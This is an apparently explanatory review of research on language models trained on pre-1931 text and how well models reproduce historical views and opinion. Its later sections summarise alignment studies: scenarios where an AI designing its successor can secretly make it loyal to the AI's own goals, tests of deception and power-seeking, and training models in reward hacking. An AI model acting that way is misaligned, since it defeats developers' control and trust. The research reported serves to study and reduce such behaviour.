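In a second test, other experts saw four unlabelled answers to each question and tried to pick the real one. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. They would have chosen the real passage and the fine-tuned model's answer about equally often if they couldn't tell them apart, but even as specialists they were wrong almost half the time.

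Neither of the human tests included GPT-1914. The experiments show that prompting and fine-tuning fell short in 2025, but they don't show that readers would have found a historical model more convincing. GPT-1914's rambling passages might have been easy to spot too.

Underwood and colleagues also doubt that training from scratch can be the general solution. A historian may want to study English clergymen in one project and Indian nationalists in the next, and training a capable new model for each context would take an impractical amount of computing and labour. This objection would be much weaker if a single model trained on everything up to 1930 could take on many different roles when prompted. The same group's later work tests, among other things, whether talkie can do this.

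### Telling a model to forget

A role-play prompt can include an explicit cutoff, such as an instruction to answer as an AI whose knowledge ends in 2018. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tried such instructions on GPT-4o and two other large models, with three kinds of question:

- Direct questions about facts that have changed, such as who is president of the United States. The models switched to the earlier answer about 82.5% of the time.
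- Words that have gained a new meaning. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the ticking of a clock. The success rate was about 70%, though an answer counted as a success if it merely moved closer to the old meaning.
- Questions that a later event affects without being mentioned. With a 2018 cutoff, the Tokyo Olympics should take place in 2020, because nobody could have foreseen the pandemic that delayed them to 2021. Here the success rate was only about 19.2%.

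Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, did much better on the third kind. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%.

Better prompts also help. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models first restate their cutoff in a sentence and then recall relevant facts with their dates. On the questions with an unmentioned cause, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. (Both figures are well above Gao and colleagues' result, perhaps because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model could answer without a cutoff.) But telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%. The researchers suspect that this reasoning brought up later facts, which the model then used.

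Even the best prompt did not keep out all later knowledge. When Asai and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B whether particular events had ever happened, with cutoffs in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier, the model still gave the wrong answer about one time in ten.

These tests look for later facts in a model's answers. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that later knowledge can also influence an answer without appearing in it. They gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. Some of the outcomes were probably in every model's training text, while others came too late for any model. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast both groups about equally well.

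Li and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on the earlier questions, but only a third on politics.

To check whether the later questions were just harder, the team used questions from late 2024, which fell before the end of DeepSeek-V3.2's training text but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, even though the two did about equally well on questions that were new to both. So leaked outcomes are the more likely explanation.

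The models' written reasoning gave almost no sign of this, as more than 98% of it contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. Reasoning models referred to later events least but kept a larger advantage than the others. This fits with their better results in Gao and colleagues' test. A model can work out that people in 2018 expected the Olympics in 2020 and still be suspiciously confident about an election whose result was in its training text.

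None of these studies measured moral judgments. However, a question about married women's work is more like the Olympics question than the one about the president. It doesn't mention the later events that changed how people write about the subject, so telling a model to forget those events may have little effect.

### Chronologic

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison so far, using 866 questions built from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question comes with a description of its context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897, and nearly all the correct answers come from the texts. In 359 cloze questions, the model supplies a missing phrase or sentence. Another 273 are writing tasks, such as composing a line of dialogue for a character in a novel. The remaining 234 test knowledge and inference, and nobody at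 the time could have answered some of them.

One writing task asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, from the point of view of the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu in 1922. Basu's real answer stresses that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous minute. One of the wrong answers, taken from a British government report of 1882, gives Macaulay much of the credit. Because both passages are authentic prose from the period, a model needs more than a period style to do well on the task.

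For 520 of the simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the model's answer with the real one, without labels, and passed it if it seemed at least as good. The other 346, including all the writing tasks, needed a finer scale. For these, Claude Sonnet 5 compared the model's answer with several others, some real and some wrong, and chose the better fit each time. The researchers used the results to give every answer a strength θ, much as chess players get ratings from their games:

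probability that A beats B = σ(θ of A − θ of B)

Here σ is the same function as in the formula for preference training. They then converted each answer's strength into a score:

score = σ( a + b × (θ of the answer − average θ of the real passages) )

They estimated b from the data and set a so that an answer as strong as the average real passage scores 90%. For example, one question was what a US Army engineer in 1861 would say about whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones. The real passages had an average strength of 2.87, while GPT-4o's answer had a strength of −1.65 and so scored 16%. GPT-4o wrote of waiting "until rifled technology matures further", and the researchers think this probably lowered its score, because an engineer in 1861 couldn't be so sure how things would turn out.

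The table shows some results from when models wrote their own answers. "Date match" measures how closely the apparent dates of a model's prose fit the dates it was asked for. A score of 100 means the fit is as good as that of real period text.

| Model | Cloze (%) | Writing (%) | Knowledge and inference (%) | Date match (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (base) | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 54.4 |
| talkie (chat) | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
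| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, both reasoning models from 2026, passed 90% on the cloze and knowledge questions. The best writing score was 71.7%, compared with 90% for real passages and 26.0% for GPT-4o two years earlier. The 2025 experiments used GPT-4o, so this progress makes them weaker evidence against prompting.

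The newest models respond to the context they are given. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong contexts, its writing score fell from 68.0% to 54.3%. But the models still tend to exaggerate whatever makes the past look different from the present. Underwood and colleagues found "thee" and "thou" in dialogue where they didn't belong, and women more pious than those in real novels of the time. This matters for research on values because a model that exaggerates piety may also exaggerate disapproval of working wives, and a reader who expects Victorians to be prim might not notice.

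The writing scores are only approximate. Six human readers agreed with each other on 67% of paired answers, and with the automated ranking on 69%. The researchers treat differences of about 11 points or more as significant, so talkie's small lead over GPT-4o in writing could be due to chance. They left out Anthropic's models because Claude was the judge.

### Why talkie did badly

Talkie scores low partly because it has trouble with the tasks themselves. To answer a cloze question, a model must read a description of the source, follow instructions and write something that fits into the middle of a passage. The base version of talkie only continues text, and the researchers think that even the chat version's training was too limited for such complex requests. Talkie is also far less able than GPT-5.6 to work through a problem before answering, which matters for questions like one from an 1895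 textbook about the force needed to move part of a lathe.

The researchers' other scoring method avoids some of these difficulties. They measured which of several given answers a model rated most probable, instead of asking it for an answer. By this measure, talkie's base version did best of the seven open models they tested. It rated a real answer most probable on 39.5% of cloze questions, 24.9% of writing tasks and 44.0% of knowledge questions. Its matched modern model did so on 18.2%, 13.6% and 34.1%.

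Much of this advantage is stylistic, because a modern model may assign a higher probability to a wrong answer just because its wording is more modern. A small amount of fine-tuning can give a modern model some familiarity with the period's style. After further training on 119 old books, the score of Qwen 2.5, a modern model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 8.6% to 36.2% on cloze questions, close to talkie's. On writing tasks it reached only 14.9%. The researchers couldn't apply this kind of scoring to closed commercial models, so we don't know how GPT-6 Astra would compare.

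More surprisingly, talkie was only fairly good at matching the style of a given decade. It did better than GPT-4.1 but worse than the GPT-5 models and the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, and its prose sounded about 13 years too late on average. Training only on old text keeps out the style of 2020 without teaching a model to distinguish the prose of 1850 from that of 1920. Talkie's corpus probably also contains more text from later decades, because more books were being published by then, and this would pull its style towards those decades.

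So researchers still need a separate model for each context, even if they have one large historical model. A researcher who asks talkie for the opinion of a clergyman in 1850 may get something closer to general opinion in the early twentieth century.

### Attitudes that barely move

Chronologic gives credit for one suitable answer, but a historian of values may also want to know how opinion was divided and how it changed. For recent decades, researchers can check a model's estimates of this against surveys. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) collected questions that two international survey programmes had asked in the same country in different years between 1985 and 2022, which gave them 10,360 pairs of results from 72 countries. They asked six modern models to estimate, for each year, what percentage of people had chosen each answer.

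To measure how far two sets of answers differ, they used the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the options into account. For a question with k options, it works like this:

distance = sum of the differences in cumulative share ÷ (k − 1)

In 1996, 1.0% of respondents in Bangladesh called army rule "very good", 5.8% "fairly good", 23.1% "fairly bad" and 70.1% "very bad". By 2018 the figures were 13.1%, 25.9%, 22.2% and 38.9%. The cumulative shares, added from "very good" down, differ between the two years by 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points at the first three options. The distance is the average of these differences, about 25 points, which is a very large shift. Yet "very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so comparing only the most common answers would have shown no change.

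The models' estimates for different years were too close together. When opinion had changed noticeably between two years, both estimates were closer to the real result for the same year in 80% to 87% of pairs, and each was closer to the result for its own year in only 9% to 15%. The models usually got the direction of large changes right but underestimated their size. Naming the year in the prompt worsened estimates about as often as it improved them.

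Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, reached a similar result with a different method. They combined ten survey questions into a position on a two-dimensional map of values and tracked 40 countries across it. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, Claude Opus 4.8 typically captured 45% of the real movement and Qwen3.6-Plus 68%, with the other two models in between. Six countries had changed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in 4 of 24 cases. Both studies use the World Values Survey, so they aren't fully independent, but the problem is unlikely to come from one way of measuring change.

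It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a model playing someone from 1913, because neither study goes back before 1985. In one exception that may be relevant, Saha and colleagues found that naming the older year improved the estimates on average for the largest shifts in opinion, in all six models. A prompt for 1913 requires a much bigger change than one for 1999, so it might move a model further. But nobody polled the public in 1913, so a researcher would have no simple way to tell whether the model had moved far enough.

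These surveys also don't show that historical models are better at this. Talkie's training text covers far more than a century, and its trouble with decades suggests it blends them too.

### Which approach suits which purpose

A leading modern model is now the better choice for a classroom conversation, a question about an obscure custom or a draft in period style. It has more information about the period than any historical model, including what later historians discovered, and it follows instructions about whose viewpoint to take. Fine-tuning is worth doing when style matters most, although in Chronologic it lowered GPT-4.1's cloze score by 27 points.

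A historical model is better when a study depends on the absence of later knowledge, because no prompt can guarantee that absence in a modern model. Open historical models also let researchers measure the probability of a text directly. Underwood and colleagues suggest measuring how the probability of a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book changes with the stated date, country or type of book. They don't think any model they tested is good enough for this yet.

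Asked whether a married woman should take paid work, a modern model will probably argue more coherently than a historical one, but the view it presents as typical of 1913 may come from what later writers said about 1913. A historical model's answer comes mostly from old text, but it may be confused or reflect another decade. A researcher could put the twelve questions that Yakura and colleagues used to a modern model playing someone from 1930, and compare its answers and reasons with talkie's. Where the two disagree, the researcher would have to check books and newspapers of the time to see which is closer.

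## How firmly does the date of the text fix the values?

Talkie's usual verdict was the opposite of GPT-5.5's on ten of twelve moral questions. The date of talkie's training text may explain the difference, but that explanation can mean several things. The strongest claim is that a model can't express a view its training text doesn't contain. A weaker claim is that the text determines which view the model expresses when nobody steers it. A third claim, which matters to people who build or use historical chatbots, is that the old views survive later training. The evidence on these three claims is uneven, and little of it comes from historical models.

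### Can a model express a view that its text lacks?

A cutoff limits facts much more strictly than opinions. Without leakage, a model with a 1930 cutoff can't use the word "genocide", which Raphael Lemkin coined in 1944, but it can still generate condemnations of the massacre of a people, because nineteenth-century newspapers often printed them.

Many opinions that now seem modern had defenders in print before 1931. Henry Salt argued for animals' rights in an 1892 book, and Edward Carpenter defended love between men in a 1908 book. A model with a few such books in its corpus may rarely produce their arguments unprompted, but a prompt that resembles those arguments could elicit them.

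The prompt can also supply what the training text lacks. Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write Python, a programming language that first appeared in 1991. Each prompt included example programs, and each model had 100 tries at a problem. One model received a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, and correctly wrote the decoding function by changing an addition to a subtraction. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples, so the models were far from able to program. But a user who sets out a modern moral argument in a prompt could probably get a historical model to repeat or slightly extend it, and the answer would then reflect the prompt more than the values of 1930.

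### What else differs between talkie and GPT-5.5

The claim about a model's default view is harder to test, because talkie and GPT-5.5 differ in much more than date.

GPT-5.5 is far more capable, and capability can change a verdict. The sentence about working wives specifies that the husband can already support the household. If a weak model fails to account for that condition, its verdict is in effect about a different act. And if old books use stronger moral words than web pages do, one-word verdicts will reflect that difference in style as well as any difference in opinion.

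Post-training may matter even more. Companies train their chatbots to handle moral questions in particular ways, so GPT-5.5's verdicts needn't match the balance of opinion in present-day text either. Yakura and colleagues accept that their results apply to the historical model as a whole, since "no available model differs from a historically-bounded one in its cutoff alone".

Comparing the existing historical models with each other doesn't solve the problem, because those with earlier cutoffs also tend to be smaller. TimeCapsuleLLM has less than a tenth of talkie's parameters, so if it gave harsher answers about wives, its size could be the reason.

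### The matched modern model

Talkie's matched modern model has the same size and design as Talkie but was trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Both are available as base models, so a researcher can also compare them without post-training.

A simple test would be to give both base models the same unfinished sentences and draw the same number of answers from each. Suppose 20 of 25 answers from talkie's base model opposed working wives, compared with 9 from the matched model and 1 from GPT-5.5 (invented figures). The difference between 20 and 9 would then be due to the text, and the difference between 9 and 1 to GPT-5.5's size, tuning and newer text. If 18 of the matched model's answers opposed working wives, most of the gap between talkie and GPT-5.5 would have little to do with 1930. It might arise, for instance, because small base models tend to complete such sentences with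 a negative word.

Nobody seems to have published such a result. Levine and colleagues compare the two models on standard tests of ability, and Yakura and colleagues recommend the matched model for future experiments.

Even this test would compare old print with the modern web, which isn't quite the same as comparing 1930 with today. An editor or publisher approved most of what talkie learned from, whereas anyone can post a web page. The old text also has scanning errors and covers different subjects. A closer control would be a third model trained on recent books and newspapers, with similar scanning errors added. Copyright would make such a model hard to build, and even harder to release.

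### Series with successive cutoffs

Another approach is to train several models of the same design on the same kind of text and change only the cutoff. Ranke-4B is such a series, with five cutoffs. If the 1929 model's answers expressed approval of working wives more often than the 1913 model's, while both models' answers about theft were the same, the added years of text would be the most likely cause.

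Such a comparison would also be a good way for Göttlich and colleagues to support their claim about reproducing a period's judgments, but their post doesn't include one.

StoriesLM changes the date in smaller steps, with neighbouring models differing by a single year of newspapers. According to the model card for the first version, the first model was trained on American newspaper articles from 1900, and each later model continues training from the previous year's model on one more year of news, up to 1963. Sarkar (2024) describes a second version with 125 models.

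These models only fill in missing words, but that is enough for a simple test. A researcher could give each model the sentence "It is ___ for a married woman to work" and track the probabilities of "right" and "wrong" from year to year. The 1963 model has had much more training than the 1900 model, so it is probably better at filling in words, and differences between their answers could reflect this as well as the date. To check, the researcher could train the 1900 model further on news from 1900 only.

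Neither series seems to have produced results on values. Other series exist mainly for forecasting. Kocur lists ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes a series with monthly versions from 2013 to 2024 and up to 4 billion parameters, and reports tests of general ability and choosing investments. These recent series could still help check the method, because surveys from the same years record what people thought. If a series didn't follow the change in opinion on same-sex marriage, there would be less reason to trust a similar series on 1913.

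A clean series also couldn't show which change in the text mattered, because the text of 1929 differs from that of 1913 in many ways. Yakura and colleagues suggest taking one model with a 1930 cutoff and continuing its training towards 1950 twice, once on text that covers the Second World War and once on text that leaves it out. Nearly everything printed in those years refers to the war, so someone would have to construct the second corpus.

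### Nine centuries of Llama

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports results on values for one series of models, but they weren't trained from scratch. The researchers started with Meta's Llama 3 and trained a separate copy further on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They then taught the copies to answer questions, using about 3,000 examples that GPT-4 had picked out as timeless and neutral on values.

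The team asked the nine models 5,104 questions and combined each model's answers into 19 scores covering moral rules, moral concerns such as loyalty and purity, and general worldview. Models from centuries far apart mostly differed more in worldview than models from neighbouring centuries, but all nine scored much the same on the moral concerns.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic parts of morality have been stable throughout history, but the models' shared starting point is at least as good an explanation. All nine began with Llama 3's answers about harm and loyalty, and further training may not have changed those answers much. The researchers also acknowledge that the models have "limited ability" to reflect historical trends in values, and later trained a second set in the hope of doing better.

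The gradual drift in worldview is more interesting, but the kind of text also changes from century to century. According to the paper, legal documents make up about two thirds of the text by length, and nearly a fifth comes from a collection of early English books. Neither source can cover all nine centuries evenly. Some of the difference between the sixteenth-century and twentieth-century models may therefore come from the difference between sermons and court judgments. Ranke-4B and StoriesLM cover much shorter periods, which should reduce the problem.

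An older method gives some independent evidence that the date of a text affects its moral vocabulary. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) used word embeddings, lists of numbers like those behind the maps of "progress" and "empire", for the text of successive periods. It inferred whether words such as "slavery" and "democracy" had moral associations and whether these were good or bad, and traced shifts over centuries. As with those maps, though, a model trained on the same text could still give various verdicts.

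### Many opinions in one snapshot

The corpus for "a 1930 model" covers a century or more of text ending in 1930, although the phrase suggests a single moment. It contains writing by abolitionists and defenders of slavery, and by colonial officials and their opponents. The model learns to continue all of these kinds of text, and the prompt affects which kind it continues.

A rough way to describe this is to treat the training text on slavery as a mixture of two kinds:

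share of answers condemning slavery = w × a + (1 − w) × d

Here w is the weight that a prompt gives to abolitionist text, a is the share of abolitionist passages that condemn slavery, and d is the share of passages by slavery's defenders that condemn it. A real model often behaves a little as if it contained a list of authors with weights, though it doesn't.

Suppose a model condemns slavery 95% of the time when continuing abolitionist text and 5% of the time when continuing pro-slavery text. If it gives abolitionist text a weight of 0.7 after a neutral prompt, it condemns slavery 68% of the time. Adding the heading "From a Charleston newspaper, 1858" to the same prompt might lower the weight to 0.1 and the rate to 14%. A heading from a Boston sermon might raise the rate to about 90%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same model, with the same cutoff, could seem to oppose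 or defend slavery depending on the heading.

The mix of sources has a similar effect. If the makers had included fewer abolitionist pamphlets, so that they had a weight of 0.5 under the neutral prompt, the figure would be 50%, even though the date of the text would be the same.

The balance between decades also matters. Underwood and colleagues point out that talkie's corpus probably leans towards the later ones. Few Americans in the 1920s argued for restoring slavery, but writers still published nostalgic novels and memoirs about the plantations. Talkie's default answer about slavery may therefore reflect those books more than the debate of the 1850s. On working wives, a corpus weighted towards the later decades would include more of the arguments that followed the First World War.

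So the claim that a text's date sets a model's default view makes sense only for a given set of prompts and sources. To test how much the date matters, one could put each unfinished sentence under many headings, such as a sermon, a medical journal and a suffrage pamphlet, and give every version to two models with different cutoffs. If the headings changed the judgments in the completions more than the cutoffs did, it would be misleading to speak of the 1913 view or the 1930 view without saying whose view it was.

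### What survives later training

The best evidence on whether pretraining has a lasting effect comes from models trained on modern text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether text about AI systems changes how a model answers when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text filtered to remove documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two were trained on ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

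The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The team generated its artificial documents from about two thirds of the scenarios and withheld the rest to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents (%) | Bad choices, withheld scenarios (%) |
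|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

These results are for base models. The models had the same design and nearly the same training text, so the comparison is controlled in a way that one between talkie and GPT-5.5 can't be. A small amount of text on the subject made a large difference, at least when it showed good behaviour.

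The filtered model was trained on very little text about AI, yet it still chose the bad option in 22% to 31% of cases, which is relevant to the claim that a snapshot limits a model's views. When the training text hardly covers a subject, a model may draw on the closest material it has. If someone asked a model with a 1913 cutoff about organ donation, its answer might draw on old arguments over dissecting the bodies of paupers. We shouldn't call that the 1913 view of organ donation, because nobody had a view on it then.

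The team next gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training included documents about well-behaved AI. Most of the difference from pretraining remained, though it had shrunk from 36 points to 25.

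The bad examples didn't have the same lasting effect. After post-training, the model whose pretraining included documents about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour in pretraining may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If old prejudices work the same way, they might be easier to train out of a historical model than its training text would suggest. This is speculation, since the experiment didn't involve social attitudes.

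Also, the post-training's safety examples mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and seeking power. So the results show that a tendency can survive later training that mostly doesn't address it. Talkie's training on etiquette manuals and cookbooks may likewise have done little to change its answers about working wives. Training with a judge that scores those answers is more likely to change them.

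The four models are small, and each run took about 20,000 processor hours, so the team couldn't repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance. The main effect is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but the finding about bad examples needs more caution.

### How little it can take

Other evidence suggests that a modest amount of later training can change a model's voice completely. MonadGPT was pretrained on modern text, but further training on 11,000 early modern texts turned it into a chatbot that gives a seventeenth-century account of the planets.

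Those texts covered many subjects, but training on one subject can also change a model's answers on others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied how often a trained character, such as an unsafe one, appears inside and outside the subject of the training. They found that the two rates are related in a fairly regular way:

probit(rate outside) = a + b × probit(rate inside)

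The probit function turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The constants a and b are the line's intercept and slope. With invented values of −1 for a and 0.8 for b, a model that showed the character in 84% of answers inside the subject would show it in 42% of answers outside, and a model that showed it in 50% inside would show it in 16% outside. Roughly the same line fitted models of different sizes from two families, Qwen and Llama.

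Shorter or gentler training reduced the spread to other subjects mainly because the model learned less of the character. If modern attitudes spread in the same way, light post-training would give a historical chatbot fewer of them, but it would also teach it less of the conversational behaviour its makers want. Mukherjee and colleagues found a partial way round this trade-off for unsafe behaviour. When they trained only the later layers, the last stages of a model's computation, the model learned the behaviour well but the behaviour spread less.

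How far a trained habit spreads also depends on the voice the model uses during training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training models in habits such as reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing it properly. A short text before each training prompt had the model speak as a character. With a character called "Competitor", the habit stayed partly confined to that character, scoring 34.6 points on the paper's measure of narrowness. When the researchers first trained the character to answer more like the model's usual self, the score fell to 2.0, meaning the habit had spread almost everywhere.

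A chatbot's post-training usually uses its default voice, so modern attitudes from this stage could affect many of its ordinary answers. They might have less influence when a prompt begins in another voice, such as that of a clergyman writing to his bishop in 1890.

These results are compatible with those of *Alignment Pretraining*, which also found evidence that later text can have a strong influence. In one variant, the team added the documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of base-model training, using about a tenth as many tokens of them as in the model that had them throughout. After post-training, this variant made bad choices 15.2% of the time, close to the other model's 13.2%. Tice and colleagues also found that good examples in pretraining gave no protection against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly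 in general.

Pretraining therefore seems to set tendencies that last through a lot of unrelated training but that a small amount of opposing training can override. For a historical model, the cutoff date would then be a good guide to the base model's range of opinions but a much poorer guide to the chatbot's. In a series like StoriesLM, each model trains on its newest year of text last, so that year may influence the model more than its share of the text would suggest.

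A researcher could test this directly by training talkie's base model on a few hundred modern answers about cooking and checking whether its verdicts on working wives changed, then repeating the test with modern answers about women's work. The researcher could run the same tests on talkie's matched modern model, using old recipes first and then old opinions about women's work. If recipes alone changed the verdicts, even post-training that avoids moral subjects could change a historical chatbot's values.

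## Whose past do the models speak for, and what can historians do with them?

Even if the opinions in a historical model's answers come from old text and survive its chat training, they may not be the opinions most people held at the time. This is a serious problem for the most ambitious use proposed for these models. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed that psychologists use them as stand-ins for people who can no longer be surveyed. For example, researchers could give a questionnaire to a model trained on Victorian writing, or use it as a participant in a simulated experiment.

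The proposal is an opinion piece that argues for the method without testing it. The hope is that such models will reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people whose writings they were trained on. In its call for a doctoral student, the Prairie Institute goes further and imagines whole populations of "virtual ancestors", drawn for example from a model trained on eighteenth-century French political tracts.

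Varnum and colleagues accept that surviving texts over-represent elites. In an interview with Scientific American, Varnum called the problem "tricky" and suggested that researchers could deal with bias in the texts by fine-tuning the models, weighting their answers, or checking them against other historical records.

### Minds or archives

Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, argues that these models have a more basic problem than a skewed sample, because they model the structure of surviving texts rather than simulating past minds or populations. That structure depends on who could write, which genres people wrote in and what later generations preserved.

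Poibeau proposes a "validity ladder" of textual, discursive and population-level claims. The working wives question can illustrate all three, though the examples here are not Poibeau's. A textual claim would be that surviving books from before 1913 often mention working wives and neglected infants together. A discursive claim would be that infant health was a standard argument in public debate about wives' work. A population-level claim would be that most people in 1913 disapproved of wives working.

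A model could support the first claim fairly directly, and anyone with the corpus could check it by searching. The second claim also needs evidence about which publications took part in the debate and who was answering whom. The third requires knowing how the people who wrote differed from those who didn't, which the model can't show. The proposal to survey stand-ins depends on claims of the third kind.

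### From a population to a corpus

People who couldn't write left little text for the models to train on. In England around 1840, about a third of bridegrooms and half of brides signed the marriage register with a mark because they couldn't write their names. Many people who could write never published anything, and a cotton spinner's letter to her sister had little chance of reaching a library.

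Libraries then kept some kinds of print more carefully than others, and scanning projects chose from what the libraries had kept. For the TimeCapsuleLLM corpus, Grigorian and Yaghoobian collected 136,302 documents from the Internet Archive. Of these, 37% are parliamentary or legal, 7.4% are medical and only 2.9% are religious, although sermons and tracts were a staple of Victorian publishing. These proportions can hardly match what Victorians read, let alone what they talked about. The two researchers acknowledge that their corpus comes mainly from print produced at the centre of the British Empire, and that it under-represents working-class people, colonised people and anything passed on by word of mouth.

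The same selection happens between countries. At a Zurich workshop that Göttlich and colleagues describe, a speaker named Ahmad argued that archives, digitisation, dominant languages and computing infrastructure are unequally distributed. A historical model built on them could therefore repeat colonial hierarchies. English is easy for model builders to work with partly because so many English books survive and someone has paid to scan them.

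Researchers can find some of the missing voices if they look for them. Among the 187 texts for their Chronologic test, Underwood and colleagues deliberately included works by women, the life story of a man who had been enslaved, and works printed in English in cities such as Dublin, Bombay and Tokyo. They say the test still rests disproportionately on elite experience, and selecting texts by hand isn't feasible for a corpus of 260 billion tokens.

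Training and sampling can narrow the range of opinion again. Underwood and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models used in place of survey respondents under-represented minority opinions. Those models simulated present-day people, but there is no obvious reason historical models would do better. Researchers who report only a model's majority verdict narrow the range further.

### Can weighting repair it?

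Pollsters face a milder form of this problem and often correct it by weighting. If young people are half as common in a sample as in the population, each young person's answer counts double. For two groups, the calculation is:

estimate = (group A's share of the population × its rate) + (group B's share × its rate)

In a hypothetical town, 70% of people live in wage-earning households and 30% in professional ones. If 40% of the first group and 80% of the second oppose working wives, then 52% of the whole town does (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80). A model trained almost entirely on the professional group's writing might estimate about 80%.

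To correct this, the researcher needs the wage earners' rate. The obvious method, prompting the model to answer as a mill hand, may not produce it. If most of what the model read about mill hands came from doctors, clergymen and factory inspectors, its answers will tend to repeat the opinions those writers attributed to mill hands. If 75% of those answers oppose working wives, the weighted estimate is 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 80, or 76.5%. The weighting has barely changed the figure but makes it look more trustworthy than it should.

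Collecting more answers from a model doesn't make them more representative of people in the past. With a thousand answers we can measure more precisely how that model responds, but we haven't surveyed a thousand people. Even a very large survey of real people can mislead if the sample is skewed. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, collected more than two million straw votes, using lists that leaned towards owners of telephones and cars. It predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election, but he won 46 of the 48 states.

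Varnum's other suggestion, checking the answers against other records, is more promising where such records exist. The only published check of this kind for talkie covers eight old poll questions, all asked after its cutoff. There are no opinion polls for 1850, but there are petitions, wills, court testimony and election returns, each covering a different part of the population.

Yakura and colleagues suggest another way around the problem, which is to have the model represent fewer people. A developer could continue training a historical model on one person's writings up to a given date, then use that person's later writings, held back from training, to test whether the model had learned how they thought. The same could be done for a community or an institution. The developer would give up the claim that the model represents a population, but could make a narrower claim that others could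 check.

### Questioning a period's assumptions

Historians can use a model without treating it as a survey. The historian Benjamin Breen opens his post in Res Obscura by inviting readers to imagine talking to "the collective consciousness of an era". This appeals to historians because they can ask about things no surviving document addresses directly. A researcher could ask a hundred versions of a question about working wives, changing the husband's income, the children's ages or the kind of work, and see which changes turn disapproval into approval. If the answers shifted when the wife was a teacher but not when she was a shop assistant, the researcher would have a lead worth following.

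A model's output doesn't represent the views of any particular person. When historians read a letter, they ask who wrote it, to whom and for what purpose. A sentence from talkie has no author or date, and it may blend a sermon of 1840 with a magazine column of 1925. Underwood and colleagues cite Breen's finding that training on nineteenth-century text doesn't necessarily give a model one coherent historical perspective. Historians can therefore use the model's answers to decide what to look for in the archive, but they can't cite them as evidence of what anyone thought.

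According to Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice*, Breen also argues that language models should be seen as historical texts. That seems safer. A reader of a 1911 encyclopedia learns what its editors compiled and doesn't assume that the public agreed with it.

Researchers can also use a modern model to classify the contents of old sources, one at a time, instead of training a model on old text and prompting it for opinions. Göttlich and colleagues describe several such projects from the Zurich workshop. Cummins and Noble extract religious language and economic information from British wills written between 1300 and 1850 to measure changes in sincere religious belief. Chen, Duffy and Weigand trace what British scientific writers meant by "race". In both projects, a historian who doubts a result can read the documents behind it. Wills also come from many people who never published anything,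 though mostly from people with property to leave.

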